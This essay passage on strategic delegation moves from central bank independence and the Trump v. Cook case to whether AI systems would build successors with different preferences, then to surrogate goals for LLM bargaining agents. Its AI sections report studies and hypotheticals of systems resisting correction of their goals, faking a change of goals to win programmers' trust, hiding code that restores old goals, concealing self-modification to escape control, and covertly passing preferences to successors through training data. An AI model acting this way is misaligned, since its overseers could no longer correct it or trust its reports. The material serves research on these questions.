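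In the earlier example, the government also gained 1 by breaking either a promise of zero inflation or the ideal contract. The table shows what happens when these actions carry different political penalties.

| Cost of breaking its own promise | Cost of breaking the banker's contract | Inflation without the contract | Inflation with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |

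The contract raises the penalty for breaking the promise in all three countries, but it lowers inflation only in the second. An average across the three would show a moderate benefit, even though two of them had none. McCallum's objection to delegation is correct about the third country but not the second.

Politicians who lose control of interest rates may also pursue the same aims by other means, which Acemoglu and colleagues call a seesaw effect. A government that can no longer order its central bank to stimulate the economy before an election might raise public spending instead. The reform could then look successful in the central bank's figures while the government still used economic policy to win votes.

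Governments can also put an ally in charge of the central bank without changing the law. An index based on law would stay the same, although the difference in preferences that Rogoff relied on would be gone. Researchers therefore distinguish independence in law from independence in practice, which is harder to measure because it depends on who the bankers are and how politicians treat them.

### A president tries to remove a governor

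US President Donald Trump, who has repeatedly called for lower interest rates, has been trying since August 2025 to fire Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors. The dispute is an unusually direct test of whether a government can take back a decision it has delegated.

The Fed's governors are well insulated from politics. They serve staggered 14-year terms, the Fed sets its own budget, and the president can remove a governor only "for cause". But their mandate isn't especially conservative. Congress asked the Fed to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, without saying that prices should come first.

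Trump accused Cook of making false statements on mortgage applications she filed in 2021, before she joined the Fed. She denies this and says he wants to remove her because of how she votes on interest rates. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. Cook sued, and a federal court allowed her to stay while the case continued.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld that order on 29 June by five votes to four. It ruled that Trump had to tell Cook what the evidence was and give her a chance to respond before firing her. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, added that "cause" must meet a substantial threshold. The key question is whether the stated reason makes a governor unfit for office or is an excuse to find a "more congenial" replacement. The Court didn't decide whether Trump has sufficient cause to fire Cook.

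The same day, the Supreme Court ruled that presidents can fire the heads of other independent agencies at will (Associated Press, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*, 2026). Congress had also protected those officials from dismissal by law, but their protections turned out to be much weaker than the Fed's. People who rely on a delegate therefore have to judge both the law's text and how courts will apply it.

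Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* calls the historical case for treating the Fed differently superficial, and suggests that the five-justice majority really made a policy judgement about the dangers of political control over money. It still expects that majority to last. Models of delegation take as given how hard it is for a government to overrule its central banker. In *Trump v. Cook*, that depended on the views of nine judges, and a single vote would have changed the result.

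Congress can also change the arrangement, but only by passing a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that Congress could define the grounds for dismissal more narrowly or remove the protection altogether.

The Fed's charter has no end date, so an opponent of change who can block legislation can protect it. The Second Bank of the United States lacked this protection. Roberts describes how Congress chartered it in 1816 and let the president choose only five of its 25 directors. Congress voted to extend the charter in 1832, but President Andrew Jackson, who opposed a bank he couldn't control, vetoed the bill. Because the charter would otherwise expire, his veto was enough to end the arrangement.

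A senator seems to have done something similar for Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed until May 2026. The Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation into whether Powell lied to Congress about building renovations. It closed the investigation in April, reportedly because at least one Republican on the Senate Banking Committee refused to let Trump's nomination of Kevin Warsh as the new chair go forward until the investigation ended. Because the president needed the Senate's consent to appoint a new delegate, a senator could protect the existing one.

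Trump is still trying to remove Cook. The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reported that in October 2026 he appointed a committee to investigate the mortgage allegations. One of its three members is his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett. The committee planned a closed hearing for 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). In November, Cook declined to attend. Her lawyer called the process unfair and said it seemed designed to hide a decision already made, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

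By early December, Cook had kept her vote for more than 15 months after Trump first tried to fire her. In the earlier example with annual wage agreements, a one-year delay was enough to remove the government's gain from surprise inflation. The law has already protected Cook for longer than that, even if Trump eventually succeeds in firing her.

### A threat can do harm even if it fails

Roberts wrote that appearing independent matters as well as being independent. The model supports this. If wage setters think there is a one in four chance that the government will replace its conservative banker, before he can set policy, with someone who shares its preferences, they expect inflation of 1.2 instead of 1 when there are no shocks.

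| | Inflation | Output | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody threatens the banker | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| The government threatens him but he stays | 1.07 | −0.13 | 2.84 |
| The government replaces him | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.56 |

A government's attempt to replace its central banker leaves society worse off whether it fails or succeeds. If it fails, the banker has to choose between higher inflation and lower output because people prepared for a successor who was never appointed. If it succeeds, the government gets some extra output, but not enough to make up for the higher inflation. The model assumes that wage setters expect the attempt, which is plausible when a president threatens it on social media.

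The banker may also change his behaviour to keep his job. Roberts argued that if a president could use any past misstep as a pretext for dismissal, a governor would consider this when voting. In Susanne Lohmann's arrangement, the banker likewise gave way after a catastrophic harvest before the government had to overrule him.

Political pressure on central banks is hard to measure. Counting dismissals would miss it at the Fed, which had none in its first 111 years, although presidents and members of Congress often tried to influence its decisions. The governors may have resisted, or they may have given way often enough that nobody needed to fire them.

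Counting conversations can also mislead, because official records may omit some of them. Trump and Warsh have spoken several times since May 2026, but the calendars the Fed publishes for Warsh don't include earlier calls that Trump mentioned in public, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026). Powell, by contrast, disclosed several meetings with Trump and issued statements about what they had discussed. A researcher using official records could therefore find less contact under Warsh just because the Fed was reporting less of it.

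Inflation isn't a good measure of the damage either. One report put it at 3.7 percent in late 2026, but by then it had been above the Fed's 2 percent target for 67 months in a row, according to *Time for Warsh to be himself*, an opinion column in The Business Times. That means it had already been too high for more than four years when Trump tried to fire Cook. The war with Iran later pushed up energy prices.

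To measure the effect of Trump's threats against the Fed, we would need to compare people's inflation forecasts from just before and just after each one. Even then, a small change wouldn't prove that the threat was harmless. People who already expected Trump to put pressure on the Fed would have little reason to change their forecasts when he did. And if they thought the courts would stop him, their forecasts would stay low because the Fed's legal protection was working.

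### The chair who raised interest rates

A president can also try to influence the Fed through appointments. Trump chose Warsh to replace Powell and, soon after Warsh took office, told an audience that interest rates would fall "very quickly", according to NDTV Profit's *'Now We Should Lower Interest Rates,' Trump Says After Warsh Call* (2026). Instead, the Fed left them unchanged in June and raised them in September. By early December, it was expected to raise them again. Trump said he didn't blame Warsh for the September increase but thought Warsh should have voted against it.

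Warsh may dislike inflation more than Trump does. He warned against low interest rates even during the financial crisis of 2008, so Trump appointed somebody with a conservative record, whether or not Trump wanted a conservative policy. But Warsh also has to work with a committee, on which all seven governors and five of the twelve heads of the regional Federal Reserve Banks vote on interest rates. Krishna Guha, an analyst at the investment firm Evercore ISI, thinks Trump blames a hostile board for constraining Warsh.

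If that is what Trump believes, removing Cook would give him another vacancy to fill, though it would change only one vote. She has always voted with the majority. He would also need the Senate to confirm her replacement, and the Republicans lost control of Congress in November.

We also can't tell from the September rise which kind of independence made the difference. With inflation that high, a chair would have wanted to raise interest rates whether they disliked inflation, had no strong views but took the 2 percent target seriously, or agreed with Trump but didn't want to be outvoted.

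## Would an AI system build a successor with different preferences?

A president who appoints a central banker has to guess the banker's preferences from past speeches and votes. An AI system that builds its own successor might be able to set the successor's preferences directly. A successor here is any later system that an AI system designs, trains or modifies, including a modified version of itself. The usual view is that an AI system would give its successor its own preferences.

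In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) argues that almost any sufficiently powerful system would protect its goals, because changing them would alter everything it does afterwards. His example is an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them, which is worse by its original standard than having no agent at all.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains why a system wouldn't choose to change its own preferences. Suppose a system that wants paperclips considers wanting thumbtacks instead. It still wants paperclips when it decides, so it will choose the goal that would lead to more of them, which is probably the old one. The ally principle applies here too, with a successor in place of a government agency.

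### When goals stay the same

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They describe a system's goal by a utility function, which scores how well things are going at each step. The system can replace this function whenever it acts, and whether it chooses to depends on how it evaluates the replacement.

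One example is a chess program that finds a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function to give every situation the top score. The program expects to win 60 of its next 100 games, but after the rewrite it would have no reason to play well and would win only 5.

| How the program evaluates the rewrite | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it rewrites it |
|---|---|---|
| By the goal it would have afterwards | 60 | 100 |
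| By its present goal, without foreseeing that it would play differently | 60 | 60 |
| By its present goal, foreseeing that it would play differently | 60 | 5 |

The first program rewrites its goal. The second is indifferent to changing its goal, so it may do so by accident. Only the third has a reason to keep its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that a system of the third kind makes only harmless changes, such as switching to faster code. In every situation it actually reaches, its successor acts as well as the original would have, by the original's standard.

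This has a drawback for the people who build such systems. If they give a system the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct that goal for the same reason that it doesn't change the goal on its own.

The proof relies on three assumptions that matter here:

1. The system discounts the future at a constant rate.
2. What the system observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself.
3. The system always finds the best action.

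*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) gives an earlier version of the result. It states the second assumption more bluntly, by requiring that the environment can neither read nor write the system's program. Hibbard also had to assume that the system changes itself only for a strict gain, an assumption Everitt and colleagues did not need.

They call the second assumption mainly technical, but it excludes most of the cases in which strategic delegation helps, because in those cases other people respond to the delegate's preferences. For example, a car buyer may offer more because he has met the stubborn brother who is negotiating for the seller. The first assumption excludes the remaining cases, because a system with a constant discount rate and a fixed goal never disagrees with its later self about the future.

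### A successor that keeps today's weights

Drop the first assumption and suppose that a system divides the value of a reward *t* days away by 1 + *t*. Like the woman who wanted to wait for her 30, on Monday it prefers 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday, but on Tuesday it will take the 16. People have to find a manager or a locked savings account to prevent this. A system that can rewrite itself has a more direct solution, which Miller and Yampolskiy describe. It replaces the weight

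1/(1 + *t*) with 1/(1 + *t* + *m*),

where *m* is the number of days since it made the change.

| Who chooses on Tuesday | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unmodified system | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 | 16 |
| The system modified on Monday (*m* = 1) | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 | 30 |

The modified system gives each date the weight it had on Monday, so by the theorem of Lattimore and Hutter it will keep to its plans.

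The successor therefore has the same preferences as the system that made it, and differs only from what that system would otherwise have become. The difference grows with time. An unmodified system always counts tomorrow half as much as today. The successor counts tomorrow 91 percent as much as today nine days after the change, and 99 percent as much after 99 days. The system also has to act promptly. If it waits until Tuesday, it will lock in Tuesday's weights and take the 16.

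Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why a system might leave its preferences unchanged, at least for a while. The most ordinary is that its developers may have made the change impossible, perhaps to protect goals they considered good.

The AI system may also dislike how the change would affect its other goals. They compare this to a woman who wants to marry a very charitable person but is annoyed when charitable people put strangers before their families. She could stop minding being neglected, but she might not want to become someone who doesn't mind.

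Third, the system may have other ways to bind its later self. It could leave that self with less intelligence, fewer resources or worse information, so that following the old plan is safer than making a new one. This method is crude, and a less capable successor will handle surprises badly, as the standing order to the builder does.

The fourth reason is that a system planning to escape human control might not want to reveal that it can change itself. The last two reasons concern systems far beyond any that exist. A system racing to claim distant galaxies might be unwilling to lose the few nanoseconds the change would take. And because *m* counts elapsed time, relativity could bring the problem back. Suppose a fast-travelling copy returns after one day by its own clock, while the original has waited nine. The copy will value tomorrow at about 67 percent of today and the original at 91 percent,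 so they will disagree about when to use their resources.

### A successor that others can see

Now suppose the system discounts at a constant rate, but others react to what its successor wants. The system has steel for 100 paperclips, and a rival could seize enough for 40. The system could retaliate and cost the rival more than it gained from the steel, but this would use up steel for another 20 paperclips. A system that wants only paperclips won't retaliate after an attack, so the rival attacks and the system makes 60.

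The AI system would do better with a successor that values revenge at more than 20 paperclips. If the rival knows this, it doesn't attack, and the successor makes 100 paperclips. Omohundro describes this as an exception to his rule and credits it to Carl Shulman. He mentions two other exceptions, which he considers unlikely: a system whose goal refers to its own utility function, and a system that would save valuable storage space by deleting part of its utility function.

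The assumption about observations rules out Shulman's case. If the rival attacks with some probability *p* whatever the successor wants, a successor that shares the system's goal makes 100 − 40*p* paperclips on average and a vengeful one makes 100 − 60*p*, so revenge only reduces the number of paperclips. The vengeful successor is worth building only because *p* falls when the rival learns about it. If the rival never learns, the system ends up with 40 paperclips.

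Miller and colleagues give three conditions that should cover most cases in which an AI system would change its preferences: it expects changing them to serve its original goal better, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly see what it wants. A system that quickly became the most powerful agent wouldn't care how others treated it, so it would have no reason to change.

The same reasoning can lead a system to build a kinder successor. In one example, the programmers of a paperclip system are likely to switch it off. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of surviving unchanged and would make 1,000 paperclips if it did, for an average of 100. A successor that cared equally about paperclips and the programmers might make only 500 but have a 90 percent chance of surviving, for an average of 450. A promise to treat the programmers well wouldn't achieve this, because the original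 system would break it once it no longer feared them.

But the system would average 900 if it could convince them that it had changed when it hadn't, so everyone who deals with it has reason to doubt the change. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might even change its goal sincerely after hiding a program that later restores the old one. The successor wouldn't want the old goal back, so it would have to spend resources searching its own code for such a program.

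Being able to change its preferences may also make a system harder to trust. A person who cheats loses their good reputation, but a system that cheated could win back its partners by visibly giving itself a dislike of cheating, so it has less to lose by cheating. Jensen found something similar for governments, whose reputation did less to keep them honest once they had a delegate to limit the damage.

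A system can also accept a series of changes to its goal, each an improvement by the goal it has at the time, and end up working against what it originally wanted. Suppose a paperclip system and a thumbtack system agree to value both products equally. A third, more powerful system then threatens war unless they adopt its goal, which is to have more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips. They agree because, under their shared goal, enough extra thumbtacks can make up for having no paperclips, and the system that originally wanted paperclips now works to reduce their number.

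The AI system could have protected itself by giving its successor a strong dislike of any further change that would be worse according to the original goal. But a partner may not trust a successor that still defers to the old goal. Miller and colleagues don't resolve this tension. Their paper shows that the theorem has exceptions, but it contains no experiments and doesn't estimate how often a real system would encounter such an exception.

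### Successors of imperfect systems

The third assumption was that the system always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) drop this assumption in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. They find that a system whose choices are only slightly worse than the best available can end up with a successor that is useless by the original system's standard.

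Suppose it can gain at most 1 at each step and counts each further step at 0.9 times the one before. A perfect future is then worth 10. Allow its choices to fall short of the best by up to 0.01. It may then accept a successor that acts perfectly for 66 steps and achieves nothing afterwards, because losing 10 after 66 steps matters less than 0.01 to it today (10 × 0.9⁶⁶ ≈ 0.0096). In general, the loss by step *t* can be as large as

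ε/γ^(*t*−1),

where ε is the largest mistake and γ is the discount factor, until nothing is left to lose. A more patient system is safer. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the collapse can't be complete for more than 900 steps.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such system would do this badly. Being able to modify itself doesn't make a system's losses grow if it always acts optimally but has slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong goal or the wrong constant discount rate. The system gains nothing from a successor that drifts like this, so the drift isn't strategic delegation.

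A designer also has a good reason to give a limited system a goal different from the designer's own. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the designer's measure of success from the reward that guides a learning agent, and look for the reward that leads to the most success by that measure. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, show that the best reward can differ from the designer's measure when the agent has limited ability to plan or learn.

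Suppose a designer values a parcel at 10 and each move a robot spends polishing the floor at 1. The parcel is five moves down a corridor, but the robot can plan only three moves ahead. Over three moves, polishing scores 3 and walking scores 0, so the robot never fetches the parcel. If the designer also rewards it with 2 for each new stretch of corridor, walking scores 6, so the robot walks and reaches the parcel. Its five moves are then worth 10 to the designer, instead of the 5 they would have been worth if it had polished.

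An AI system that gives a successor an unfamiliar reward may only be making up for the successor's limits. A robot that could plan five moves ahead would fetch the parcel with the designer's own values and wouldn't need the extra reward. Nobody has to know about that reward for it to work, and the designer isn't trying to bind anyone. Better planning wouldn't remove the need for the vengeful successor, because its purpose is to change what the rival does.

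### What the argument needs

The full case for expecting an AI system to choose a successor with different preferences has four premises:

1. The system foresees that its plan will fail if it keeps its present preferences, or lets them shift as they otherwise would.
2. It can shape what the successor wants.
3. The change will be hard to undo.
4. The others whose behaviour it hopes to influence can verify the change.

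A system whose own ranking shifts needs only the first three, because its successor will keep to the plan whether or not anyone is watching. A system that wants to deter a rival or reassure its programmers needs all four.

### Does the system foresee a conflict?

A system needs a reasonably stable ranking of two dates before it can foresee that the ranking will change. Researchers have looked for such a ranking in language models by asking them to choose between sums of money paid at different dates.

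*Utility Engineering* (2025) tests how language models choose between $1,000 now and other amounts after one to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve, in which value falls with delay *t* like 1/(1 + *t*), fits GPT-4o's choices much better than a constant discount rate does. Across several models, the hyperbolic curve fits better as the models get larger. This looks like the kind of discounting that makes people break their plans.

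But the choices all compare a delayed reward with one available now, so they don't show whether the model would change its mind as the dates approached. The weights 1/(1 + *t*) and 1/(1 + *t* + *m*) are identical on the first day, when *m* is zero, so a system that will break its plans and one that has already locked them in would give the same answers. To tell them apart, researchers would have to offer the same two dated rewards again after some of the wait had passed.

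The researchers also excluded from the main analysis models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve. This may partly explain why *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports less orderly results. It has models choose between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. A sensible chooser should wait more often when the extra reward is larger or the delay is shorter, but most of the models, including several that reason before answering, don't show this pattern.

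*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models discount future rewards between three and eight times less steeply than people. At the paper's human rate, a reward 30 days away counts for about 72 percent of an immediate one. At a rate typical of the models, it would count for about 89 percent. But the models' patience depends on the setting. When asked to reason step by step, a small model becomes less patient, while a model twice its size becomes more patient.

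They also tested whether models can take a deadline into account. An investor chooses between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, but needs the money within one to five years, so only the first option can arrive in time. The small model at the centre of the study chose the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. The size of the reward made almost no difference.

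The strongest of 29 other models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time. Some smaller Claude models did so by using a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. So leading models can often work out which plan meets a deadline, and the inconsistency of small models is poor evidence of how leading models behave. But choosing correctly for an investor is easier than predicting how one's own choices will change.

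Questions about money may also be a poor way to measure patience. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that anyone who can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate should discount money at that rate, however impatient they are to spend it. A language model has no use for the $1,000, and its answers may just reproduce what people tend to say.

The closest evidence on the strategic case comes from another experiment in *Utility Engineering*, which asked models to compare possible futures, including some in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to losing their strongest preferences, which fits the usual view that systems want to keep their goals. However, these futures offered nothing in return for the reversal, whereas the paperclip system changes its goal only because it expects more paperclips as a result. The experiment also measured stated preferences, and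 the researchers say it doesn't show that present models actively resist changes.

### Can it shape what the successor wants?

An AI system can help build its successor without influencing the successor's preferences. For example, it might only write code that makes training faster.

Still, one model's output can change another's preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, researchers used language models to simulate a citizens' assembly, then trained a small Llama model to match the assembly's choices. The Llama model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73 to 91 percent.

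Such a transfer can also happen without anyone noticing. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model's preference for owls increased, although the sequences never mentioned owls. The preference generally transferred only when both models had started from the same base model.

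In both experiments, people chose which preference to pass on, but the results show that a system with control over training data could shape its successor. Even without such an effort, successors may resemble their predecessors. *Utility Engineering* finds that models' preferences become more alike as the models get larger, and suggests this is because they learn from overlapping data. An AI system that wanted a successor with unusual preferences would have to counteract this tendency.

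### Will the change last?

McCallum objected that a government can break a central bank contract as easily as its original promise. A system that rewrites itself avoids part of this problem, because the delegator no longer exists and can't take the decision back. The successor could still restore the old goal, but by the theorem, it has a reason not to. It now values revenge, so it would consider a successor without a taste for revenge worse. The argument that systems preserve their goals therefore also explains why a deliberately altered system could stay altered.

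This protection is weaker if the original system keeps running alongside its successor and can retrain it. For current systems, the larger obstacle is that the developer can retrain or replace either one. A model can't credibly threaten a rival with retaliation by its successor if the developer could soon remove the successor's preference for retaliating.

### Can anyone check?

Miller and colleagues propose that a system could prove what its preferences are by showing its code, or by letting a trusted program inspect the code and report only the utility function. The system might also rewrite itself to make the function easier to find. These methods would suit a system whose goal is written in one place, but a language model has billions of numerical weights and no line of code that states its preferences.

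Asking an AI system about its preferences isn't enough to establish what they are. *Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o's choices imply very different values for lives in different countries, although the model may deny this when asked directly. Observers would learn more from many choices than from one statement, but a system that expected to be tested could choose its answers with the test in mind.

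Researchers can sometimes detect a model's preferences from its internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a small model, and the best one correctly identified whether the model was leaning towards the short or the long term 99 percent of the time. They also changed the preference by adding a fixed pattern to that activity, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Adding the pattern slightly more strongly made the model's writing worse.

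However, intervening at the layer where they could read the preference most accurately had only a weak effect on what the model chose, and intervening at a different layer worked better. A rival that relied on such a reading could be right about what the successor represents internally and still misjudge what it will do, which is what the rival needs to know before deciding whether to attack.

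## What happens when AI agents act through subagents with other goals?

An AI system that wants a successor with unusual preferences has to train one, and a rival then has to work out what the training did. A subagent, which is an AI agent that another AI agent starts and instructs to do part of a task, is much easier to make because a page of instructions is enough. If the woman selling her car used an AI agent, the agent could start a subagent with instructions to refuse any offer under 9,000, and she wouldn't need her brother's help.

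The seller could also send the buyer a copy of the subagent, and he could make it a thousand low offers to see whether it ever accepts one. To learn the same about the brother, he would have to risk losing the car. But the seller can replace a subagent as easily as she created it, and she can run others with different instructions that the buyer never sees.

The buyer may also use a subagent, in which case no person takes part in the negotiation. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) models such settings, where several people each delegate decisions to a machine and the machines then interact.

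### Programs that read each other

Delegation is fully visible in Tennenholtz's 2004 model, where each player submits a computer program that reads the other players' code before acting. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes a simple program of this type. It cooperates if and only if the other program's code is identical to its own.

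Suppose the two firms that compete on quantity use such programs. Each owner submits one that makes 7.5 units if the other firm's program has the same text, and 10 units if it doesn't. Both firms then make 7.5 units and earn 112.5. If one owner switched programs, her rival would make 10 units, and she could earn at most 100. The owners therefore share the monopoly profit without a court to enforce an agreement or a second year in which to punish cheating. Katz's finding that hidden contracts change nothing doesn't apply here, because each program can read the other's instructions.

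This arrangement is fragile, since one extra space in either text would end the cooperation. But it lets each owner know exactly what she is facing.

### What a prompt doesn't prove

A subagent built on a language model is also software, but the buyer learns much less by reading it. Its behaviour depends on its numerical weights and on the text it has received, including its instructions, or prompt. Suppose the seller shows him a prompt instructing the subagent to refuse any offer under 9,000. He still has to know that the subagent is using this prompt, that nobody will send it another message after he makes his offer, and that the model will obey. He can't tell whether it will obey by reading the weights. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so even a thousand refusals of 6,100 don't guarantee that it will refuse the next time.

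*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) makes a similar point about any delegate who is supposed to have different preferences from the delegator. Others will believe in those preferences only if they can see in some detail how the delegate makes decisions. This is sometimes possible, but it seems infeasible when the decisions take place in people's heads.

Better transparency could also make negotiations more dangerous. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that if AI systems could verify one another's decision-making, aggressive commitments might become more credible and therefore more attractive. If the seller's and the buyer's subagents each lock in a demand before checking the other's, they reach the same outcome as the brother and the aunt did, but faster.

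### A harmless target for threats

In 2017 Tobias Baumann proposed a less confrontational way to use a delegate with unusual preferences. The delegator gives the delegate a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that others can threaten instead of something she values.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) imagines a rival who threatens to pay for negative advertising unless a business leaves the local market. Suppose that leaving would cost the owner 60 and gain the rival 40, while the advertisements would cost the rival 10 and the owner 100. The owner's AI agent responds to the threat, and it gives in to such threats three times out of four.

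She now makes the agent dislike the rival burning 10 of his own money as much as it dislikes the advertisements. Burning the money would cost him the same as the campaign but would not harm her. If he threatens to burn it, the agent gives in as often as before, because it considers the two threats equally bad.

| | He threatens to advertise | He threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in (three times in four) | Owner −60, rival 40 | Owner −60, rival 40 |
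| The agent refuses and he carries out the threat | Owner −100, rival −10 | Owner 0, rival −10 |
| Average | Owner −70, rival 27.5 | Owner −45, rival 27.5 |

With a surrogate goal, the owner gains 25 on average and the rival loses nothing, so he has no reason to resist it. An agent that never gave in would be better for her if the rival believed it wouldn't, because he would then make no threat. But he would lose the 27.5 he otherwise expects, so he has a reason to test the agent or to commit himself before she does. If he carries out his threat to advertise, she loses 100.

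Oesterheld and colleagues add that the owner doesn't have to judge how strong her position is. To pay the rival to leave her alone, she would have to estimate what his threats were worth to him.

However, the rival in this example has no reason to prefer the harmless threat either. The owner could give him a reason by making the agent slightly more resistant to the harmful threat. If the agent gave in to threats of advertising only 70 percent of the time, the rival would average 25 from them and would rather threaten to burn money. But if he never noticed the surrogate goal and threatened to advertise anyway, the owner's average loss would rise from 70 to 72.

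A bigger problem is that the owner doesn't share the surrogate goal. Once the rival threatens to burn his money, she would like the agent to refuse, because giving in costs her 60 and refusing costs her nothing. If he expects her to overrule the agent, he will go back to threatening to advertise. She is like the teacher who wanted her students to expect an exam but would rather not hold it. The surrogate goal works only if the rival believes that the agent has it and that the owner will let the agent act on it.

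### Better for both sides, however the agents would have played

A surrogate goal is an example of what Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, call a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the delegates would have played. In every row of the table, the owner does at least as well with the harmless threat, and the rival does exactly as well, so the owner would benefit even without knowing how often her agent gave in.

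In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the players tell their delegates to consider only some of the available strategies and to value the outcomes differently than the players do. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in what the options are called. An AI agent with the surrogate goal might well treat the two threats alike, but a human negotiator might not take seriously somebody who threatened to burn his own money.

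Because preferences are hard to verify, Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for improvements based on promises that others can check afterwards. In their example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim its share by announcing it or by sending its navy. If both make announcements, each gets a payoff of 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both send their navies, they fight and each gets −10. They can't agree on a compromise if each expects to get 5.

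Instead, each country secretly writes down "announcement" or "navy", and they reveal their choices together. They have already agreed to replace every result with an arrangement that gives each country 0.6 times its original payoff, plus 2. A payoff of 5 stays at 5, 0 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3.2 and −10 becomes −4. (The paper's table has −5.5 for the last, which doesn't fit its formula.) This is possible because the countries can draw lots for control of the whole seaway, which is worth more in total than splitting it. Neither would normally claim all of it, because a country that did so on its own would face international outrage.

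The formula preserves the structure of the original game, so each country should write down whatever it would have done anyway. Afterwards, everyone can see whether both kept the agreement, and courts or concern for reputation can enforce it. The countries don't need delegates, and nobody has to find out what anyone really wants.

### Agents that can read each other and still miss each other

DiGiovanni and colleagues show why transparency alone doesn't prevent deadlock. Suppose two people ask their AI assistants to arrange a meeting in one of three slots. Each person has a different favourite slot, and gets 3 from meeting in it and 1 from meeting in either of the others. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both people get 0.

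Suppose two people each submit a program to agree on a meeting time, and the programs can read each other perfectly. Each person expects the other's program to insist on its owner's favourite slot unless it faces a program that never gives way. The best response is to submit a program that never gives way. Both people do this, so the meeting doesn't happen, even though the programs can read each other.

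To avoid this, each person can add a renegotiation step to their program. The program first works out what would happen if both programs followed their original instructions. If the result is wasteful and the other program will renegotiate to the same better outcome, both switch to it. In the example, they could switch from no meeting to the third slot, which gives each person a payoff of 1.

But people can disagree about which improvement to choose, just as they disagreed about the slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by having each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept, depending on what the other accepts. They prove that under certain assumptions, people have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee each person at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. Here that is 1, since the efficient outcomes give one person 3 and the other 1, and the method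 can't guarantee more.

The main assumption is that nobody expects the other side to punish a willingness to renegotiate. That seems reasonable if offering to renegotiate doesn't weaken a person's original demand. The model also assumes that programs can read each other's code precisely and confirm that it follows a given template, which nobody can yet do with a language model's weights.

### Giving a language model a surrogate goal

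Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can behave as if they had a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the harmless version, the company threatens instead to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times and compared how often a model gave in to each threat.

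They tried four methods:

1. explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt;
2. training the model on examples of the desired responses;
3. dividing the work into three steps, so that the model first detects a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original;
4. using the same three steps with a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

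Training the model on responses made its answers to the two threats most alike. The three-step method did nearly as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. With GPT-3.5, however, the three-step method produced valid answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to rewrite the threat.

The researchers also checked whether the surrogate goal affected behaviour elsewhere. For example, an agent that will pay to stop a blackmailer from burning his money shouldn't also campaign against artists who burn banknotes. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody made a threat, the three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percent, and training changed them by about 9 percent. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 percent if the models could reason before answering and by more than 10 percent if they couldn't. It also made Claude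 3 Opus much worse at standard tests, mostly because the model refused more questions.

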